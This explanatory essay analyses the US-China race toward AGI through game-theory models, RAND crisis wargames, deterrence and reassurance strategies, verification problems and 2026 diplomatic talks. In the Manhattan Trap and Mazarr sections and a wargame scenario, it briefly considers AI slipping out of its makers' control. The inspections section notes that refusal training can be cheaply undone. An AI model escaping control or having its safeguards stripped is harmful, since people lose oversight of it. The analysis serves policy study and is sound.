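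With c = 20, a country that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, since 70 is more than 62. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should still accelerate, because the shared cost will fall on it anyway. This is a coordination game, in which either mutual restraint or a race is stable once both sides expect it.

With these numbers, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back too is above 12/20, or 60%. If c were only 13, it would need to be about 92% sure. The two countries could therefore agree that racing was a bad idea and still race because each moderately doubted that the other would hold back. This supports Kreps's view that uncertainty is dangerous, though only where c is large enough for restraint to be possible.

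Leaders could also abandon restraint if they came to value winning more highly. If they thought it was worth 160 instead of 100, the gain from accelerating alone would rise to 24, and both countries would race even with c = 20. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries see the costs and benefits in the same way, but a race may start even if only one government is convinced that it should accelerate. If American leaders thought c was 8 and Chinese leaders thought it was 20, the Americans would accelerate whatever China did, and the Chinese would follow once they expected the Americans to accelerate.

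AGI will probably come after years of smaller decisions, so Abraham and colleagues also model a version in which the countries choose in each round whether to race or hold back, until one of them builds AGI. In the meantime, the countries benefit from ordinary AI progress. Because the choice repeats, each can promise to hold back as long as the other does, and to race permanently if the other cheats.

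When c = 8, the countries would race if they chose only once. In a repeated version, each country might earn 2 per round when both hold back, 1 when both race, and 3 in the round when it cheats. If there is a 90% chance that AGI will not arrive in a given round, holding back is worth 88 and cheating is worth 74. If that chance is only 10%, holding back is worth about 70 and cheating about 73. An agreement that works while AGI seems far away can therefore collapse when it seems close, because the threat of a future race becomes a weaker deterrent. The agreement also requires each country to be able to detect cheating, which is hard with AI.

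*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a competition in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. In the simplest version, cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. Wonder weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike each make the competition worse. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, repeated play can make cooperation possible. In both models, so can a large enough danger to both countries. In Root's model, that danger builds up over time and includes misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology to others.

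### What the crisis games found

RAND has also had people act out such crises in its "Day After" games. Players sit as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security, and have to recommend a response. According to RAND, each scenario is both an acute crisis and a sign of where AI is heading. Girven writes that by the autumn of 2025 the team had run 52 two-hour games using nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. That works out at about 13 players per game. The number of games is now in the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

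In the Two Moonshots scenario, China begins a huge AGI programme, and then an American company claims to have reached AGI. The formula fits the finding by Predd and colleagues that players who believed in a first-mover advantage were more aggressive, since they thought the gap between A and B was large. Another scenario, Robot Insurgency, is more about losing control of AI than about a rival state. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) bases its results on four runs. Even if all four runs of a game ended the same way, the true frequency of that ending could be as low as about one in two.

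An older game, Intelligence Rising, puts players in charge of rival governments and companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games over four years. It reports that AI races were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that companies' interests often clashed with their governments'. These findings are the impressions of the people who ran the games, who may have remembered the dramatic games best.

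Such exercises are good at revealing problems nobody had thought about, such as which official would have to make a decision, but they cannot show how likely a war is. An article in War on the Rocks explains that wargames usually have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, and that they push players to act when real officials might not. A player with two hours has to recommend something, even where a government could wait three weeks for better intelligence. The Day After games also simulate only the American side. The organisers decide what China does, so the games cannot show whether two frightened governments would drive each other towards war.

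The models by Abraham and colleagues and by Root, the Day After games and the Perry World House collection are all connected to RAND's work on the geopolitics of AGI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups. Philanthropic gifts partly fund RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, which says that donors have no influence over its findings.

### The Manhattan Trap

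In November 2024, the congressional commission on China called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap*, published the following month, argues that the usual reasons for racing to build AGI also count against doing so.

Katzke and Futerman start from the two main assumptions behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give the first state a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. If so, they argue, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip plants to stop it. They see only three ways for the United States to avoid that risk. China might not understand what was at stake, which contradicts the second assumption. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or China might expect to win the race itself,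 in which case an American victory is far from certain.

A country that won the race to AGI would still be in danger. An AI able to defeat a superpower's army could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it. It would give a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, which is also when it would be hardest to control. If the Americans kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have enormous power at home, so the project might destroy American democracy, which it was meant to protect.

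Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. This corresponds to the coordination game in the RAND model. They reach it because they think the danger grows with the prize, whereas Abraham and colleagues treat the two as independent and list this among their model's limitations. If c is a fixed fraction k of the gap between A and B, the condition for racing becomes

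0.5 − x > k

With x = 0.3, a country should race unconditionally only if the danger is less than a fifth of the gap, however powerful AGI turns out to be. On this view, convincing leaders that AGI will be more powerful should not make them keener to race. In practice it may, because a leader can believe that AGI will be powerful without believing in the danger.

The argument does not quite fit the commission's proposal, because the commission asked for AGI and Katzke and Futerman mostly discuss superintelligence. They accept that a state might benefit from spreading AGI through its economy without gaining a decisive advantage. If the commission only wanted faster growth, the argument would not apply, but the commission would also have less reason to want a Manhattan Project.

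If neither government believes that AGI would give a decisive advantage, the military case for racing disappears, along with China's reason to attack. The argument is still valid, but neither government would act on it. Companies would continue to compete for customers and could still lose control of the systems they built.

In the harder case, which is also the closest to the present, some American officials believe AGI would give a decisive advantage and most Chinese leaders probably do not. If China saw no threat, it would not attack, so the United States could race without that danger. The other two dangers would remain because they depend on what the AI can do, regardless of what China thinks of it. But a Manhattan Project for AGI would need a very large budget and the support of Congress, and might itself convince Chinese leaders that they had something to fear.

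Katzke and Futerman also treat belief as all or nothing. A leader's belief that there is a 10% chance of AGI bringing a decisive advantage could justify spending billions on a race, but would rarely justify attacking a nuclear power. In the earlier model of preventive war, with a war cost of 0.4, a state attacks only if it puts the chance of a dramatic shift in power above about 44%. Two governments that both put the chance at 10% could therefore race for years without either having a good reason to attack.

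## What could lower the risk?

Two governments can race to build AGI for years without attacking each other, and Karl Mueller's chapter for Perry World House describes three strategies that could help keep it that way. A state can protect its AI projects so that an attack would fail, threaten retaliation so that its rival expects to lose more than it gains by attacking, or reassure its rival so that an attack seems unnecessary. Most governments would combine the three, but Mueller warns that they can work against each other. For example, a state cannot hide its data centres to protect them and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival.

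### Making an attack fail

A state can protect its AI programme with air defences, camouflage, stronger buildings, better cybersecurity and spare capacity, perhaps in allied countries. It has to pay for most of this in advance, and it has many things to protect. If the data centres are well defended, an attacker can target power lines, chip factories or engineers instead.

Protection also deters less when the attacker has little to lose by trying. Suppose a state values stopping a rival's project at 100, and puts the downside of a missile strike, mostly the risk of war, at 30. It should hold back if the strike's chance of success is below 30%. If the downside of a cyberattack is only 1, the attack is worth trying whenever its chance of success is above 1%. Good cybersecurity might therefore stop most attacks without discouraging anyone from trying.

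A rival may see a hidden or hardened project as preparation for a bid for dominance. It fears the AI itself, and any measure that makes the project harder to stop makes the AI more likely. Mueller thinks this problem is limited, because most protective measures give a state little that it could use to attack. That is true of a backup power supply, but a backup power supply still makes the project harder to stop. Hiding a project is probably worse in this respect than building a second data centre in plain sight, where the rival can at least see what it is dealing with.

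Mueller's first strategy also includes destroying the rival's means of attack before it can use them. This would itself be a preventive attack, and he notes that it could start a major war.

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, relies mainly on protection. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding, so that leaders do not have to launch on a warning that may be false. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to get better at countering any new weapons a rival's AI helps produce. They aim to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep as many options open as possible for later leaders, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Either the United States or China could start on this without the other's agreement.

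The two halves of the strategy would support each other if both countries adopted it. In the two-period model of preventive war, with a war cost of 0.2 and a weight of 0.9 on the future, a state with a 60% chance of winning now attacks unless it expects at least a 53% chance later. If the rival's better protection lowers the state's current chance to 45%, the state waits as long as it expects at least a 37% chance later. Its own work on countermeasures makes that later chance easier to reach.

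The main objection to Rideout is the expense. Duplicate sites and tighter security slow companies down, and Mueller expects American AI companies to resist unless someone convinces them of the need. As a possible answer, a separate RAND paper argues that as damaging AI incidents become more common, the companies and countries that handle them well may gain an advantage over their competitors. That is a good argument for backups and cybersecurity, which also protect against criminals and accidents, but a weaker one for missile defences around a data centre, which would help only in a missile attack.

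### Making an attack costly

Threatening retaliation may cost the United States less than protecting every target, because it already pays for armed forces that could fight China. The threat should deter a large attack fairly well. Small attacks are harder to deter, partly because retaliation in kind may not hurt enough. A state that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own AI projects to ruin the leader's, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen. The threatened punishment therefore has to reach beyond AI, and the rival may doubt that the United States would start a wider conflict over corrupted files.

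A government can make its threat more believable by announcing exactly what would trigger it, but a rival can then safely do anything just short of that. A government could also put its data centres near cities. This might deter an attack, since one that killed civilians would be more likely to escalate, but it would make any attack that did happen much deadlier. *Superintelligence Strategy* instead recommends building data centres far from cities.

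Threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker that expects to stay hidden. Mueller considers the ability to trace attacks one of the few measures with no real drawback. Tracing could also prevent a war by showing that a suspicious failure was not an attack. By contrast, building more forces that can retaliate may frighten the rival they are meant to deter, because such forces can usually strike first as well.

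### Making an attack unnecessary

In 1941 Japan attacked the much stronger United States because Japan's leaders thought peace on American terms would be worse than war. Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling much the same if they were about to lose the race to AGI decisively. Threatening them with a more damaging war might not help. They would need a better alternative to war, such as access to the technology, joint research or some openness about American plans.

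Reassurance is slow because states judge each other by their records and believe actions over words. Sharing technology also makes a rival stronger, and either side can withdraw a benefit later. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they arrive continuously and stop if the recipient misbehaves. He also suggests that the leading state avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its military, which is much easier than providing rewards. American officials could do this immediately, but companies that need investors have strong reasons to exaggerate.

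In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep watching the other's progress and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Above all, both would make their societies more resilient, for example by strengthening power grids and disaster recovery.

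Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to be much better at some tasks than others. If so, there will be no single moment when one state becomes able to dominate the rest, and states will have less reason to attack pre-emptively. He worries more about a growing number of smaller disasters, such as an AI-designed pathogen or a model that causes harm by itself, which threats between great powers would not prevent. He also thinks MAIM, the proposal to deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, rests on a misreading of the Cold War. Peace then depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike, whereas MAIM would make first strikes a standing policy.

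However, if an intelligence explosion squeezed years of progress into months, the state that was behind would be most tempted to break its promise when keeping it mattered most. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold could change how leaders think, but he replies that a resilient country would have less to fear even then, and that neither government has so far behaved as if such a threshold were near. Under his plan, each side would also try to stay level with the other, which is hard to tell apart from racing if both try to keep a small lead for safety.

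### Promises that a stronger state would keep

Mazarr admits that promises alone would not be enough. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI and Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it became able to. The difficulty of making such a promise believable is called the commitment problem, and AGI makes it worse in two ways. Even if the penalty for breaking a promise seems large today, it might be trivial to a country with superintelligence. The country's leaders may also be replaced, or having so much power may change them.

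The United States could not convince Chinese leaders of its restraint just by giving up something valuable. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 3 to any American government. A restrained government would never try to dominate China, while an aggressive one would, and values domination at 10. If the United States shows good faith by giving up something worth 2, both kinds of government will do it, since each gains more than that by avoiding a war, and the aggressive one has even more to gain. Chinese leaders therefore cannot tell from the gesture which kind of government they face.

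A deposit works better. Suppose the United States gives a third party something worth 12 and forfeits it if it attacks. A restrained government gives up nothing in the long run, and an aggressive one would not attack because it would lose 12 to gain 10. But if AGI made domination worth 100, a deposit of 12 would no longer deter an aggressive government from attacking.

Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips as the deposit. The United States could keep a large number of them in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to deal with the host and the rival at the same time. Patell and Guest concede that this is far outside anything the American government would consider today.

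China has had something like this arrangement by accident, because its companies rented a great deal of computing power in foreign data centres. While they depended on it, the United States could threaten to cut them off. The United States cut off much of that access with its rules of November 2026, so it has less to threaten China with in a crisis.

More ordinary measures are also possible. Congress could require a president to consult it before a first strike. The Pentagon could tell more members of Congress about secret weapons that AI helped to design. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Patell and Guest think each of these would be too weak by itself but that several together might be enough. A consultation requirement would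 need careful wording. One earlier war powers bill covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, but an AI-run attack might involve no service members and end sooner. New rules for AI weapons could also backfire by leading China to think that such weapons are coming.

The strongest promise would be one the United States could not break, for instance because its AI systems refused to help with an attack that threatened another country's survival. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. A model that is good at science could also help to invent weapons even if nobody asked it for a weapon. The restriction would also have to carry over to each new model that earlier models helped to build. A technique for making an AI's values permanent could also lock in bad ones.

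Patell and Guest argue that the United States would itself benefit from making concessions to China, because a war between them would be terrible even if the United States won. Some Americans would object to making concessions to an adversary, but Patell and Guest point out that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces during the Cold War for stability instead of victory. The promise might not need to be permanent. If China expected to catch up within two years, it would mainly need to feel safe for those two years.

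If China were ahead, it would have fewer ways to reassure the United States. It has no independent legislature that could delay an attack and no voters who could punish leaders for breaking a promise. It could still deposit chips abroad or open its laboratories to inspectors. American leaders would probably want more proof of this kind from China because they could rely less on its institutions.

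### Keeping military AI recognisable

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Perry World House, doubt that any treaty could limit AI itself, since its civilian and military uses are so alike. They suggest deliberately making military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI. A "cartel" of leading states and companies could agree that military AI must run on special chips or isolated networks, carry a digital watermark, and be able to explain its decisions. Members would share their best military AI only with countries that followed the same rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group sets conditions on nuclear exports.

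Rockets offer a precedent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in remote underground silos to protect them, while their space programmes still launched from above ground. This made the two easy to tell apart, although neither country had done it for arms control.

The American chemical industry accepted the rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion could have cost it $600 million a year. Governments buy a lot of AI, so they could give AI companies a similar reason to accept rules by buying only from those that do.

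If the cartel worked, a Chinese analyst who saw a data centre in Texas without the military features would have less reason to think it was being used to prepare for war. But armed forces are moving in the opposite direction. Hegseth's strategy puts speed first, and adding special chips and watermarks would take time. He could change the purchasing rules to require them, but he would have to give up some speed.

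A more basic problem is that a government could cheat by secretly using an unmarked civilian model to plan a war, and nothing in the model would reveal this. Vaynman and Volpe accept that their cartel is possible only if secret advantages are small and short-lived and the first state with AGI does not gain a massive chance to eliminate its rivals. The cartel could therefore reduce misunderstandings in a long competition, but it would do little to calm a government that believed a civilian laboratory was about to produce a decisive strategic advantage.

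### What inspectors could check

Most of these proposals would work better if each side could check what the other was doing. Inspectors could count chips, visit large data centres and read the records of long training runs. They might then confirm that no declared site was training a giant new model.

According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, before a rival felt safe, it would also need to believe that the models it knows about cannot be used to destroy it, or would refuse to help. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they cannot prove that it lacks one. Anyone who holds the weights can also cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse, so inspectors would have to make sure that nobody had altered the model after the test.

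The rival would also need to believe there are no secret models. Suppose a country has AI chips equivalent to 10 million H100s, and inspectors account for 99% of them. The missing 1% could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the company's 2026 Claude models needed less than that. Inspectors could also miss a better algorithm, a copy of the weights on a hard drive, or chips that a company says are serving customers but are running AI systems that do research.

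Closer inspection would detect more of this but would expose more secrets. Vaynman and Volpe explain that states could accept inspectors in their nuclear power plants because the plants reveal little about their armed forces. An AI inspector might have to see algorithms, training data and the ways a military uses its models. Inspections could also help an attacker by revealing which of fifty data centres holds the most advanced project, how the company cools that centre and where it keeps the backups.

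Iraq's experience shows that the fear of inspections being used for spying is reasonable. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections there to listen in on Saddam Hussein's security services. A few weeks before those reports, American and British aircraft had bombed some of the services' buildings.

Better technology could make it easier to check compliance without exposing secrets. Researchers have proposed building devices into AI hardware that would enforce agreed limits automatically, so a company might not have to show anyone its code. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that these devices could take several years to develop. Until then, the two governments could probably verify a limit on the largest training runs, but not an assurance that neither was close to AGI.

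### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments are talking about AI but have agreed on very little that either could check. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they decided to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which is a good reason for the United States to attend but also for Chinese officials to be careful about what they say.

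China and the United States held the first AI dialogue under their trade negotiations in the US in September, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their official statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but they are not specifically about superintelligence, because the Trump administration uses that term for all AI. The next round was scheduled for November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

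Wang Zhiyuan, a Chinese commentator, thinks the incident channel was a response to the American military's false report about a Chinese cargo ship. CNN revealed the false report two days before the September talks. Neither government has linked it to the channel, and they had already agreed in May to talk about AI safety.

In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that in September President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

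A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Wang adds that the two sides had not agreed on who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report, and that China does not want the United States to decide alone.

The Cold War hotline shows how a direct line between rival leaders can help. In June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship, and Soviet vessels nearby could see that this was true. If an American official called Beijing to say that a sudden burst of activity at a data centre was routine, Chinese leaders would have no comparable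 way to check. A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions and that people should always be involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. The Chinese state news agency's account, republished in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), says only that Xi wanted closer communication on AI's security risks and wanted AI to stay under human control, and does not mention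 military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

The two governments also disagree about wider rules, though both will currently accept direct talks. At the same Shenzhen gathering, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China wants the United Nations to be the main forum, its foreign ministry said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

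Even a good channel would help mainly with accidents and false alarms. If Chinese leaders correctly believed that an American company was about to build AGI, there would be no misunderstanding to clear up, and they would want a kind of guarantee that neither government has yet offered. Public statements do not make clear whether the AI round promised for November took place separately from the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could at least agree there on who answers messages sent through the channel and what counts as an incident, since neither country would have to open a data centre to the other to do so.
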